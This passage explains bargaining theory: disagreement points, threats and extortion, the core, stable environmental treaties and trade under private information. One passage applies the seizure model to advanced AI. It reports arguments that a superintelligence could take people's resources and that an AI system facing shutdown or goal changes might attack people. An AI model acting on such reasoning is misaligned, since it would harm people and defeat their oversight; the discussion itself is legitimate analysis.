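Lotteries and turn-taking can enlarge the feasible set, but whether it contains a joint gain also depends on the disagreement point. Bill and Jack's disagreement point was easy to find, because without a trade each man kept what he owned. In other situations, several payoff vectors could reasonably be called the result of not agreeing, and the choice among them can determine whether the feasible set contains a joint gain.

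Treutlein gives a two-player example. We can think of player 1 as choosing whether to help player 2, and player 2 as choosing whether to help player 1, harm player 1 or do nothing. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Player 2 helps | Player 2 does nothing | Player 2 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 helps | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Player 1 does nothing | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without the last column, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The last column lets player 2 harm player 1. If player 1 does nothing, harming player 1 lowers player 2's payoff by 1 and player 1's by 6.

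### Four candidates

- The status quo is what the parties have now. Suppose an earlier contract already has both players helping, and it stays in force until they replace it. Then d = (4, 4).
- The Nash equilibrium is what happens if each player does what is best for itself. Both do nothing, so d = (3, 3).
- A player's guaranteed payoff is the most it can be sure of getting whatever the other does. Player 1 can be sure of −3 and player 2 of 3, in both cases by doing nothing.
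- The threat point is what happens if each player has bound itself in advance to some action in case the talks fail, and has chosen that action to get a better deal. Here player 2 would harm and player 1 would do nothing, so d = (−3, 2).

Maximising the product of the gains over each of these points gives very different agreements.

| Disagreement point | Payoffs without agreement | Nash bargaining solution |
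|---|---|---|
| Status quo, with both helping | 4, 4 | No joint gain |
| Nash equilibrium | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Guaranteed payoffs | −3, 3 | 2, 5 |
| Threat point | −3, 2 | 2.5, 4.75 |

The status quo is usually the easiest disagreement point to observe, but it may not last if a player refuses to agree. If the old contract is about to expire, the players will fall back to (3, 3) unless they renew it. Renewing it is then a joint gain, even though it leaves both players where they are today.

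The Nash equilibrium is a natural prediction for parties who can't bind themselves to anything, but a game may have several. At the narrow bridge, for example, both drivers would do better by always yielding than in the equilibrium worth (2, 2), but no outcome is better for both than the equilibrium worth (4, 1). Treutlein avoids this problem when utilities are additively separable, because each agent then has a best action that doesn't depend on what the others do.

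Guaranteed payoffs are safe minimums, since nobody has a reason to accept less than it can secure alone. But the players' guaranteed payoffs may not be possible together. Player 1 is held to −3 only when player 2 harms it, and player 2 then gets 2, not its guaranteed 3. Even with lotteries, player 2 can't get more than 2.5 while player 1 gets −3. Using this pair as the disagreement point counts the harm to player 1 but ignores what player 2 loses by inflicting it.

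### Choosing what to threaten

The threat point comes from Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which extended his earlier theory to situations where the parties can threaten each other. In his model, each player first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree. They then bargain, with the result of those two commitments as the disagreement point.

In Treutlein's example, the relevant part of the Pareto frontier runs from (2, 5) to (4, 4), and every point x on it satisfies x₁ + 2x₂ = 12. Measured from (−3, 2), the product of the gains is

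(x₁ + 3)(x₂ − 2),

which is largest when player 1's gain is twice player 2's. The gains are then 5.5 and 2.75, so the payoffs are 2.5 and 4.75. To reach them, player 1 always helps and player 2 helps a quarter of the time.

Neither player can improve this deal for itself by committing to something else. If player 2 gave up its threat and committed to doing nothing, the disagreement point would be (3, 3) and player 2 would get 4 instead of 4.75. If player 1 committed to helping even when harmed, the disagreement point would be (−4, 2) and player 1 would get 2 instead of 2.5.

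Player 1 therefore gains 5.5 by the definition of a joint gain, but ends up with 2.5, which is 0.5 less than if the two had never negotiated and each had done what was best for itself. Whether the agreement benefits player 1 depends on which disagreement point we compare it with.

Nash also defended the threat point with axioms. One of them holds that a player can't do better by having fewer possible threats. Nash's players can already bind themselves to any threat they like, so they gain nothing by removing their other options. If they couldn't bind themselves, a player who could do nothing but harm would be more frightening than one who had a choice.

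The outcome therefore depends on whether the players can make such commitments. If the talks failed, player 2 would get 3 by doing nothing but only 2 by harming player 1, so player 1 might not believe the threat. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, stress that Nash's conclusions mean little unless the threats are binding. Like the economist Thomas Schelling, they doubt that people can often bind themselves in this way. They treat other threats as empty talk unless carrying them out would be in the threatener's interest.

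Some threats are easier to believe because the parties carry them out while they bargain. Workers on strike lose pay every day, but each day also costs the employer money and may bring a better offer. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) extend Nash's reasoning to players who interact repeatedly and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting.

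Threats might matter even to agents who never communicate. Suppose player 1 believes that if it departed from the compromise, player 2 would turn out to have harmed it. Player 1 then expects 2.5 from the compromise and at most −3 from anything else. If player 2 believes that player 1 would turn out to have done nothing if player 2 departed from the compromise, player 2 expects 4.75 from the compromise and at most 3 from anything else. Treutlein proves that beliefs of this kind can always support the agreement reached from the threat point. He still thinks threats are probably less relevant to agents without contact than to ordinary bargainers, because agents without contact can't make threats.

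### Trade or extortion

To predict what player 1 will agree to, we have to include in the disagreement point any harm that player 2 has committed to inflicting if player 1 refuses. It is less clear that we should include this harm when we judge whether player 1 has benefited. Treutlein suggests that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and so should not measure their gains from a point that an opponent has threatened to bring about.

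To follow this advice, an agent has to be able to tell extortion from trade. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes extortion as a departure from a default outcome. The extorter can leave the default alone or make a threat, and the victim can then surrender or resist. Among the conditions for extortion are these:

- The extorter likes surrender best. Player 2 gets 4.75 from the agreement, against 3 at the equilibrium.
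- The victim would rather have the default than surrender. Player 1 gets 3 at the equilibrium and 2.5 from the agreement.
- The extorter would rather not carry out the threat. Player 2 gets only 2 by doing so.

With the equilibrium as the default, player 2's demand meets all three conditions. If we make (−3, 2) the default instead, the same agreement is better for both players and looks like an ordinary trade. We can't tell from the payoffs which default is right.

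Hard bargaining can sound like extortion too. Player 2 might say that it will help only if it gets nearly all the benefit. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* calls this brinkmanship and argues that extortion is much more powerful. In Treutlein's example, only a threat of harm can push player 1's payoff below 3, because if player 2 just refuses to deal, player 1 can always go back to the equilibrium.

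One way to choose a default is to ask whether the target would be better off if everyone knew that it never gave in to threats. If player 2 knew this about player 1, player 2 would gain nothing by committing to harm, and the two could bargain from (3, 3) and get 4 each. If player 1 were known to refuse every deal, including honest ones, it would get only 3. By this test, player 1 should have a reputation for accepting trades and ignoring threats. It needs that reputation before player 2 commits. If player 1 refuses after that, it loses 5.5 units.

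Philosophers who write about coercion have proposed several other defaults. Robert Nozick counted a proposal as a threat if it made the consequences of an action worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected to be, but he has only made them a worse offer. Frankfurt preferred to compare the proposal with what would happen without the proposer's contribution. Customers would have nothing to buy if the merchant weren't there, so even his higher price is an offer.

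Setting the default by imagining the other party absent works less well for a lifeguard who demands a large payment before rescuing a drowning swimmer. Without the lifeguard, the swimmer would drown, so the swimmer seems to gain from paying. Alan Wertheimer used cases like this to argue that the default should be what a person has a right to. The swimmer has a right to be rescued, so the lifeguard is threatening to withhold something he already owes.

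Rights give a definite disagreement point where people agree about them, but parties often bargain because they disagree about their rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer himself allowed several baselines and thought the choice between them depends on what is at issue. The same seems true of disagreement points, since the swimmer's lawyer needs a different one from an economist predicting what the swimmer will pay.

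### Walking away and waiting

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein distinguish three ways parties can fail to agree, even without threats. A party may leave for its outside option, the best alternative elsewhere. An external event may end the talks. Or the parties may go on arguing indefinitely, and each gets its impasse payoff, which is what it receives while there is no agreement. In a pay dispute, a worker's outside option is a job with another employer, and the impasse payoff is what the worker lives on during the strike.

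Economists often treated the outside option as the disagreement payoff. In Housman's exercise, the 4 dollars A would get without an agreement raised A's share of the 10 dollars to 7, leaving B with 3. Suppose instead that A must leave the talks for good to collect the 4 dollars, and that neither person gets anything while they talk. If A had nowhere else to go, two equally patient people who can make offers quickly would divide the 10 dollars equally. A's threat to leave shouldn't change this, because A would be giving up 5 dollars to get 4.

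If A could get 6 dollars elsewhere, A's threat to leave would be believable, and B would have to match the 6 dollars. But B wouldn't have to offer more, since A couldn't do better by leaving.

| What A can get by leaving | Shares if this is A's disagreement payoff | Shares if it is only an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5, $5 | $5, $5 |
| $4 | $7, $3 | $5, $5 |
| $6 | $8, $2 | $6, $4 |

Outside options determine whether a deal is possible. If A could get 6 dollars elsewhere and B could get 5, no division of 10 dollars would satisfy both, even though many divisions would be better for both than arguing forever. We therefore have to compare agreement with each party's best alternative to find out whether a joint gain exists. Predicting how the parties will divide that gain may instead require starting from what each would get if they never stopped arguing.

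The risk that the talks will break down brings the alternative back into the calculation. In Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, the parties have a reason to agree either because they are impatient or because the talks may collapse. Both models lead to the Nash solution as these pressures become negligible, but they call for different disagreement points. When both pressures are present, the 1989 survey gives party i's disagreement payoff as

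λbᵢ / (λ + ρᵢ),

where bᵢ is what the party gets after a breakdown, λ is the rate at which breakdowns occur and ρᵢ measures the party's impatience. Suppose A would get 4 dollars after a breakdown and B nothing. If λ is equal to both parties' impatience, A's disagreement payoff is 2 dollars, and A gets 6 of the 10. If the risk of a breakdown matters far more than impatience, the disagreement payoff approaches 4 dollars and A's share approaches Housman's 7.

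Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, ran a laboratory test of the two ways of treating outside options. One prediction used them as disagreement payoffs in the Nash solution. The other, based on the best strategies in a model of the bargaining itself, was that an outside option has no effect unless the bargainer would otherwise take it. The second prediction performed well compared with the first.

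People don't always follow either rule. In a later experiment where they could bargain however they liked, the rule supported by the 1989 experiment came closest to the agreements on average, but the most common agreement was an equal split. Some people accepted an equal split that gave them less than they would have got without an agreement.

The prediction also depends on the bargaining procedure. It assumes that a party who wants to leave must first hear an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Shaked studied bargainers who can leave as soon as the other side refuses their offer, as traders might do over the telephone. They can then present an offer as final, and the other side believes them in some equilibria but not in others.

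Ray and Vohra (2024) extend the idea of an outside option to groups. In their theory, what a smaller group could get by itself limits which agreements are possible, but the parties don't subtract it from their payoffs when they measure their gains.

### When one side can take what it wants

When parties can't walk away from each other, failing to agree may mean a fight. Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, give the example of two siblings who dislike each other and have inherited ten euros. If they went to court, the stronger sibling might win seven euros and the weaker three, but their lawyers would cost them five and two euros respectively. The disagreement point is therefore (2, 1), and the siblings can save the other seven euros by not fighting.

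The Nash solution divides those seven euros equally, so the siblings get 5.50 and 4.50. Esteban and Sákovics argue that this ignores the stronger sibling's power once the disagreement point is fixed. When both siblings accept that the stronger will get at least two euros and the weaker at least one, only the remaining seven are in dispute. A fight over those might again waste most of the money and leave the stronger sibling with two and the weaker with one. They can therefore count on four and two euros in total, which leaves four to argue about. If they keep reasoning this way, they end up with about 6.67 and 3.33, the same two-to-one ratio as in the fight.

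The weaker sibling gets something on either theory because the stronger one would lose a lot by fighting. A party that is easy to rob has worse prospects, and comparative advantage doesn't remove this danger. When A bought cloth from B, B's two lengths saved A two loaves, and B wouldn't sell them for less than the one loaf it could bake instead. If A can seize the cloth by giving up less than a loaf a day, A does better by seizing it than by any trade that leaves B better off than working alone.

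Suppose a raid costs A half a loaf. A then gains 1.5 loaves by raiding, and B is left with nothing. Both do better than this if B hands over the cloth for a quarter of a loaf, because A then gains 1.75 loaves and B gets some bread. But B could have baked a whole loaf if A had left it alone. The two are dividing only the half loaf that A saves by not raiding, so the less a raid costs, the less B can get.

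B has some protection if A wants cloth that B hasn't made yet, because A can't steal it. B can refuse to weave more than it needs for itself until A pays in advance. The economist Peter Leeson studied such an arrangement in west central Africa before colonial rule, where producers dealt on credit with traders who could otherwise have robbed them. The arrangement works only if the stronger party is patient enough to value future goods and can't force the weaker one to produce them.

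It doesn't work if A wants B's land. Suppose the land is worth V to A and costs c to seize. If they make peace instead, A gets the land and whatever B's work is worth to it, g, but has to give up s to leave B enough to live on. Seizing the land gives A V − c, while peace gives it at most V + g − s. Even a stronger party with no objection to violence will therefore prefer peace if

g + c > s.

Comparative advantage can make g positive, but that doesn't guarantee a joint gain over seizing the land. There is no such gain if B's upkeep exceeds the value of B's work by more than the losses from a fight.

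Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how large these quantities would be if AI systems became much more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejects the argument that comparative advantage would keep people safe, because that argument leaves out the possibility that one party will take the other's resources. In his view, a superintelligence would have its own uses for the matter and sunlight that people need to live, and people could not make it lose much by taking them. On these assumptions, g and c are tiny, but s is not.

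The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider a situation in which AI systems and people can still seriously harm each other. If people can switch off an AI system or change its goals at will, it has little to lose by attacking them, and people who expect an attack have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make enforceable contracts. Each side could then gain from a long series of small trades, and would lose the later ones by starting a fight.

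Yudkowsky could accept that such trades would help while the two sides are roughly matched, and Salib and Goldstein's argument doesn't require people to have anything to offer a system that can do without them. The disagreement is partly about how long human work will be worth more to a system than the resources people need, and how long people will be able to inflict serious losses on an attacker. Legal rights can make peace more valuable as long as a court can enforce them, but a system that could safely ignore the court would again compare what people offer with what it could take.

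## Is a gain for everyone enough to hold the group together?

An agreement that makes everyone better off gives no party a reason to leave alone. That is enough to hold two parties together, because neither has anyone to leave with. With three or more parties, some may do better by leaving together. In Eriksson's example, A, B and C would all gain by sharing equally with D, but they would gain more by agreeing among themselves and leaving D out.

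### Dividing one unit by majority

*Cooperative Games* (Manea, 2017) describes a game in which three people can share one unit of output and any two of them can decide who gets it. One person alone gets nothing, so d = (0, 0, 0) and an equal split of ⅓ each is a joint gain. But two people can vote to take ½ each instead. The person they leave out can then offer one of them 0.6 and keep 0.4, and whoever that deal leaves out can make another offer.

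No division puts an end to this. The core is the set of outcomes that no subgroup can improve on for all its members by acting on its own. Since any pair can take the whole unit, a division (x₁, x₂, x₃) is in the core only if every pair already has the whole unit:

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.

Adding these gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3, so the three people would need at least 1.5 units between them. They have only 1, so the core is empty.

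If all three together could produce 1.5 units, while each pair could produce only 1, then a split of ½ each would be stable. Any total above zero allows a joint gain, but the group needs at least 1.5 to stay together. Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley proved a general version of this result in the 1960s for parties who can pay each other freely. Manea explains it by imagining that each person has one unit of time to divide among the groups they belong to. If every pair works together half the time, the three pairs produce 1.5 units in total. The core is non-empty exactly when no such timetable produces more than the whole group can.

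With two parties, a gain for each is enough to hold the group together. If they produce at least as much together as they would separately, any division of the total that gives each at least what it could get alone is in the core.

Markets can also be stable with any number of people. Manea proves that if everyone trades at the same prices and supply equals demand, the result is in the core, meaning that no group could make all its members better off by trading only among themselves. If a group could, each member would end up with goods that cost more at market prices than the goods they brought, since otherwise they would have bought them in the market. But the group has only the goods its members brought, so the total cost of its goods can't increase.

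If the core is empty, then whatever three people agree on, some two of them have a reason to reopen the talks. They may still settle on a division, perhaps because they get tired of negotiating or keep a promise to the first partner.

### When two parties do better alone

The core can also be nonempty and still exclude the Nash bargaining solution, as Treutlein shows with a three-party example. Each cell below lists what a party's choice contributes to parties 1, 2 and 3, and each party's payoff is the sum of the three contributions it receives.

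| | Own goal | Goal that 1 and 2 share | Everyone's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Party 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Party 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | – |

Without an agreement, each party pursues its own goal and gets a payoff of 3. In the Nash solution, parties 1 and 2 put two thirds of their effort into everyone's goals and the remaining third into the goal they share, while party 3 keeps pursuing its own goal.

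| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Parties 1 and 2 cooperate alone | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Party 3 gains the most from the Nash solution, though it does nothing for the other parties. Parties 1 and 2 can get 5 each without party 3, so the Nash solution is not in the core. Treutlein notes that its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, has the same problem. It gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, and party 3's maximum is the largest.

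The outcome (5, 5, 3) is in the core, but party 3 gains nothing from it or from any other outcome in the core. Parties 1 and 2 can provide party 3 with 2 units by giving up half a unit each, but party 3 would have to give up 3 units to make up their loss. So although many outcomes would benefit all three parties, each of them gives parties 1 and 2 a reason to leave.

### When their deal harms the third

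Party 3 is no worse off when the other two leave it out of that agreement. In Treutlein's second example, it loses a lot.

| | Own goal | Goal that 1 and 2 share | Compromise with party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Party 2 | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Party 3 | 0, 0, 5 | – | – |

Party 3 happens to benefit when the other two each pursue their own goals, as a beekeeper benefits from a neighbour's orchard, but it gets nothing when they pursue the goal they share.

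| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| All three compromise | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Parties 1 and 2 cooperate alone | 8 | 8 | 5 |

If the equilibrium is the disagreement point, the compromise is both a joint gain and the Nash bargaining solution. But parties 1 and 2 can get 8 each without party 3, whose payoff then falls to 5.

No other agreement solves the problem. To improve on the equilibrium for everyone, an agreement must give party 3 more than 15. To be stable, it must also leave parties 1 and 2 unable to do better together. Suppose each of them puts some effort into its own goal. A party that moves a little of it to the shared goal loses 1 unit for every 4 the other gains, so both gain if both do it. Moving effort from the compromise to the shared goal helps both of them directly. They therefore have a reason to leave unless at least one of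 them already puts everything into the shared goal. But then party 3 gets at most 6 from the other one and 5 from itself, for a total of 11, which is less than the 15 it gets in the equilibrium.

Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point. Party 3 gets 15 at the equilibrium only because parties 1 and 2 are not cooperating with each other, and they have good reason to start. They don't need party 3's consent, so party 3 can't stop them by refusing.

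### What a departing group expects

Whether a group gains by leaving depends on what everyone else does next. Treutlein proves that the core is never empty if utilities are additively separable and anyone who leaves expects the worst from the others, within limits. He assumes that each outsider will belong to some group, possibly a group of one, and do something Pareto optimal for that group. A party that leaves then expects each outsider to make the smallest contribution to its utility that any such choice allows.

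The limits exclude threats like player 2's in the last section, because making yourself worse off to harm someone else is not Pareto optimal for any group you might join. But they allow outsiders to do harm by cooperating with each other. In the second example, party 3 has to expect that parties 1 and 2 will pursue their shared goal if party 3 stands alone, so it can count on only 5 instead of 15. The outcome (8, 8, 5) is then in the core, even though party 3 gets 10 less than at the equilibrium.

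The proof uses the same idea as Manea's timetables. Suppose each pair among three parties could secure certain payoffs for its members, and each party would get the same payoff in either of its pairs. Let each party toss a coin to decide which of its two pairs to act for. Because utilities are additively separable, expected contributions add up even though the coins are separate. When the other two parties act for the pair they form together, they contribute at least as much to the third as the worst it could have expected from them as outsiders. Together, the three parties can therefore give each party an expected payoff at least as high as its pairs could have secured. The same argument works for other collections of groups, and a theorem by Herbert Scarf then implies that the core is non-empty.

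In the majority game, any two of the three people can secure ½ each, but all three can't have ½. Additive separability fails because the effect of one person's vote depends on how the others vote.

The worst-case assumption makes leaving less attractive, which enlarges the core. It may be too pessimistic, because an outsider's choice that is worst for one member of a departing group may be good for another, so the members can't always all face their worst case at once. If departing groups were more optimistic, the core would contain fewer agreements, and in the second example it would be empty if party 3 still expected 15.

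Treutlein suggests setting the disagreement point at what each party could expect alone, under the same assumption. At least one stable outcome then gives every party at least its disagreement payoff. But the Nash solution can still be unstable. In the second example, the new disagreement point is (5, 5, 5) and the Nash solution is (7, 7, 11), which parties 1 and 2 would still abandon for 8 each.

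### Treaties that countries can leave

In Treutlein's examples, two parties leave because they can do better by themselves. A country may leave an environmental treaty because it benefits from the other members' efforts whether or not it belongs. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) concluded that this incentive leaves treaties that nobody can enforce able to do little when many countries share a resource.

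In the simplest version of the model, N identical countries each decide how much pollution to cut. Every unit that any country cuts is worth w to each country, and cutting q units costs a country cq²/2. Countries that sign the treaty maximise their combined net benefit, while each of the others maximises its own. The treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, assuming that the other countries stay in or out as before but adjust their cuts.

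Barrett (1995) works through a case with ten countries, w = 10 and c = 0.25, in *The economics of international agreements*, a report he wrote for the FAO, the United Nations agency for food and agriculture. These are some of the results.

| Signatories | Net benefit to each signatory | Net benefit to each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
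| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 11,800 | 94,000 |
| 8 | 13,600 | 26,200 | 161,200 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Full cooperation gives every country more than five times what it gets without a treaty. But if all ten sign, any one of them can get 32,600 instead of 20,000 by leaving. Members continue to have a reason to leave until only three remain. Each of the three gets 4,600 whether it stays or leaves, and Barrett assumes that it stays. This three-country treaty is stable and achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

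We can see why the number is so small by comparing what a country loses and saves by leaving a treaty with s members. Total cuts fall by 2(s − 1)w/c, partly because the remaining members now do less. The country that leaves therefore loses 2(s − 1)w²/c in benefits, but it saves (s² − 1)w²/2c in costs. Staying is worthwhile only if

2(s − 1) ≥ (s² − 1)/2,

which means that s can't be more than 3. The answer doesn't depend on w or c, or on whether there are ten countries or two hundred.

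### Large treaties with little to do

Larger treaties can be stable if each further cut is worth less than the one before. In that version of the model, Barrett found that the number of signatories could be anything up to N, depending on costs and benefits. But when many countries were involved, most would sign only if full cooperation was hardly better than none, a result he called the paradox of cooperation.

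Timing is part of the explanation. According to the summary of earlier research in *Stable IEAs when countries choose emission and abatement separately* (Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, 2022), only small treaties are stable if all countries choose their cuts at the same time. Larger treaties become stable if the signatories choose first, but they improve welfare very little. Moving first lets signatories leave some of the cuts to outsiders, which makes membership more attractive.

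In the second model in Barrett's 1994 paper, countries meet repeatedly and can punish any country that breaks the agreement. If they could commit to ending all cooperation after a single violation, they could sustain full cooperation among any number of countries, as long as they cared enough about the future. But after a violation, they would all do better by forgiving it and starting again. Barrett therefore allows only punishments that the other countries wouldn't want to call off.

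The FAO report applies this second approach to rich countries that pay poorer ones to conserve biodiversity. In the table, c measures how steeply the cost of conservation rises, and the other parameters stay the same. The last column is calculated from Barrett's formulas.

| c | Most countries that can sustain full cooperation | Gain from full cooperation among 20 countries | Gain as a share of what they get without it |
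|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1,823 | 67% |
| 1 | 7 | 124 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 23 | 1.7 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 71 | 0.02 | Less than 0.001% |

Twenty countries can sustain full cooperation only in the last two rows, where conservation is so cheap that they would pay for nearly all of it without a treaty. In the first row, cooperation would raise their net benefits by two thirds, but no more than three countries could sustain it. Barrett warns that these are rather special models, but he thinks they reflect a general difficulty. When there are many countries, one country's cheating does each of the others little harm, so they have little reason to punish it severely.

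### Later work on the paradox

Economists have since corrected some of Barrett's mathematics. Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, point out that his simulations allowed countries to have negative emissions. Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi (2002), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved the main model analytically and found that with five or more countries, a stable treaty has only two, three or four members. Larger treaties can be stable when some countries have already cut their emissions to zero.

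Later work supports the main conclusion. Finus, Furini and Rohrer fully prove it analytically in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*, thirty years after the original paper. In *The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters*, the same economists extend the result to countries that can also protect themselves against environmental damage, and again find that stable treaties either include few countries or form when there is little to gain from cooperating.

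Differences between real countries don't necessarily help. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), Pavlova and de Zeeuw found in 2013 that they can make large treaties stable, but only if the treaties include countries that contribute little to the common good.

Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, reports simulations of climate treaties among twelve world regions, based on estimates of each region's costs and benefits. Full cooperation would raise the total net benefit over a century from 1,960 to 6,031 billion dollars. Yet if any region may join and none pays another, no treaty is stable. China can cut emissions cheaply, so an efficient treaty would require it to cut a lot, but in the model it benefits little. The European Union's cuts are more expensive, so it would have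 to cut less, but it would benefit much more.

Payments between members help. The most successful of six rules for sharing the gains allocates them in proportion to emissions. It supports a treaty between the United States, China, Eastern Europe and the energy exporters, which raises the total gain to 3,418 billion dollars, or about 36 per cent of what is possible. Finus advises readers to draw only qualitative conclusions from such models. In a newer model, from *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), stable treaties shrink as temperatures rise, which suggests that waiting makes the problem harder.

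These results depend on what countries expect to happen if one of them leaves. Barrett assumes that the other members carry on. Some economists instead use a version of the core in which all cooperation ends once anyone leaves. In Barrett's example, a country that left the treaty of ten would get 3,800 instead of 20,000. Even nine countries that left together would get only 16,600 each, so full cooperation would be in the core. Finus objects that this is a very strong punishment, and that a theory in which everyone cooperates can't explain why countries find cooperation so hard.

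Finus also mentions farsighted stability, under which countries consider the whole chain of departures that might follow their own. If we apply it to Barrett's example, a treaty of eight is stable. If one member left, two more would follow, and the first would end up with 11,800 as an outsider to a treaty of five, instead of 13,600 as a member. The treaty of eight achieves about three quarters of the possible gain, compared with 12 per cent for Barrett's treaty of three, although the costs and benefits are the same.

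Countries can also design a treaty that makes staying out less attractive. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that hadn't signed and offered payments to some that did. As Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts, India at first planned to produce more of these chemicals but joined in 1992, when it was losing potential export markets and could expect help with the costs. The Paris climate agreement has no comparable incentives. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) considers trade restrictions for a climate treaty but warns that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends separate but linked agreements, including some on individual gases.

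## Why do parties fail to agree when all could gain?

With only two parties, neither can leave to make a separate deal, yet pairs often miss agreements that would benefit both. In the earlier car example, the seller would accept as little as 5,000 dollars and the buyer would pay up to 7,000. But neither knows the other's limit, and each may get a better price by pretending to be less flexible. If the seller refuses to go below 6,500 dollars and the buyer refuses to go above 5,500, they miss a trade that would have benefited both.

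### Bluffing about value

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) ask whether a better bargaining procedure could prevent this. In one of their examples, an object is worth c to its seller and v to a buyer. Each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each trader knows only their own. Half the time v is higher than c, so both could gain. If they traded every time that happened, their combined gains would average 1/6, counting the cases without a trade as zero.

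Suppose a buyer and a seller each write down a price, and they trade at the average of the two if the buyer's is higher. If both wrote down their true values, they would never miss a gain. But a seller who expects the buyer to be honest does better by asking for slightly more than their true value. This raises the price in every trade that still happens, and the only trades lost are those that would have gained them little.

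The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game in which the seller asks for ⅔c + ¼ and the buyer offers ⅔v + 1/12. They trade only if v exceeds c by at least ¼. With c = 0.4 and v = 0.6, for example, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a joint gain of 0.2.

Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no procedure can produce higher average gains, as long as each trader can refuse to take part after learning their own value. Gains are limited because a procedure has to leave traders enough gain to stop them from bluffing. A buyer can always act as if he valued the object slightly less than he does. He then gets what a buyer with that lower value would get, plus a little extra whenever he trades, because the object is worth more to him. To stop him from bluffing, his expected gain must rise with his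 value, v, at a rate at least equal to his chance of trading.

If the buyer and seller traded whenever the buyer's value v was above the seller's cost c, a buyer with value v would trade with probability v, and his expected gain would have to be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, sellers would also need an average of at least 1/6. Together they would need at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so somebody else would have to pay the difference.

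The traders need smaller gains if they give up the least valuable trades. Suppose they trade only when v exceeds c by at least g. The gains they create then average 1/6 − g²/2 + g³/3, and the gains they must receive average (1 − g)³/3.

| Smallest gap, g | Chance of trade | Gains created | Gains needed to stop bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 40.5% | 0.162 | 0.243 |
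| 0.25 | 28.1% | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.083 | 0.042 |

The two amounts are equal at a gap of ¼, where the gains average 9/64, or about 84 per cent of 1/6. The traders miss the 44 per cent of mutually beneficial trades with the smallest gains. At a gap of ½, trade creates more than the traders need. A profit-seeking broker who controlled all trade between them would choose this gap and keep the difference, 0.042, blocking more of the worthwhile trades than bluffing does.

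The general theorem assumes that the buyer's and seller's values are independent and can fall anywhere within two overlapping ranges. It also assumes that the traders don't mind risk and value each extra dollar equally. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two traders can sometimes capture every gain if they would pay more for the object when they were richer. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also cites several proofs that markets with many buyers and sellers capture almost all the gains from trade.

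### When everyone knows there is a gain

Now suppose the seller's value is between 0 and 0.4 and the buyer's is between 0.6 and 1. Both know from the start that they can gain from trading, and a fixed price of 0.5 always leaves both better off. Neither has a reason to bluff, because nothing they say can change the price.

A fixed price can also work when a gain is uncertain, if only a few values are possible. In another of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer. Both can gain only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3. They would both accept a price of 2, while a seller with a value of 4 or a buyer with a value of 0 would refuse it.

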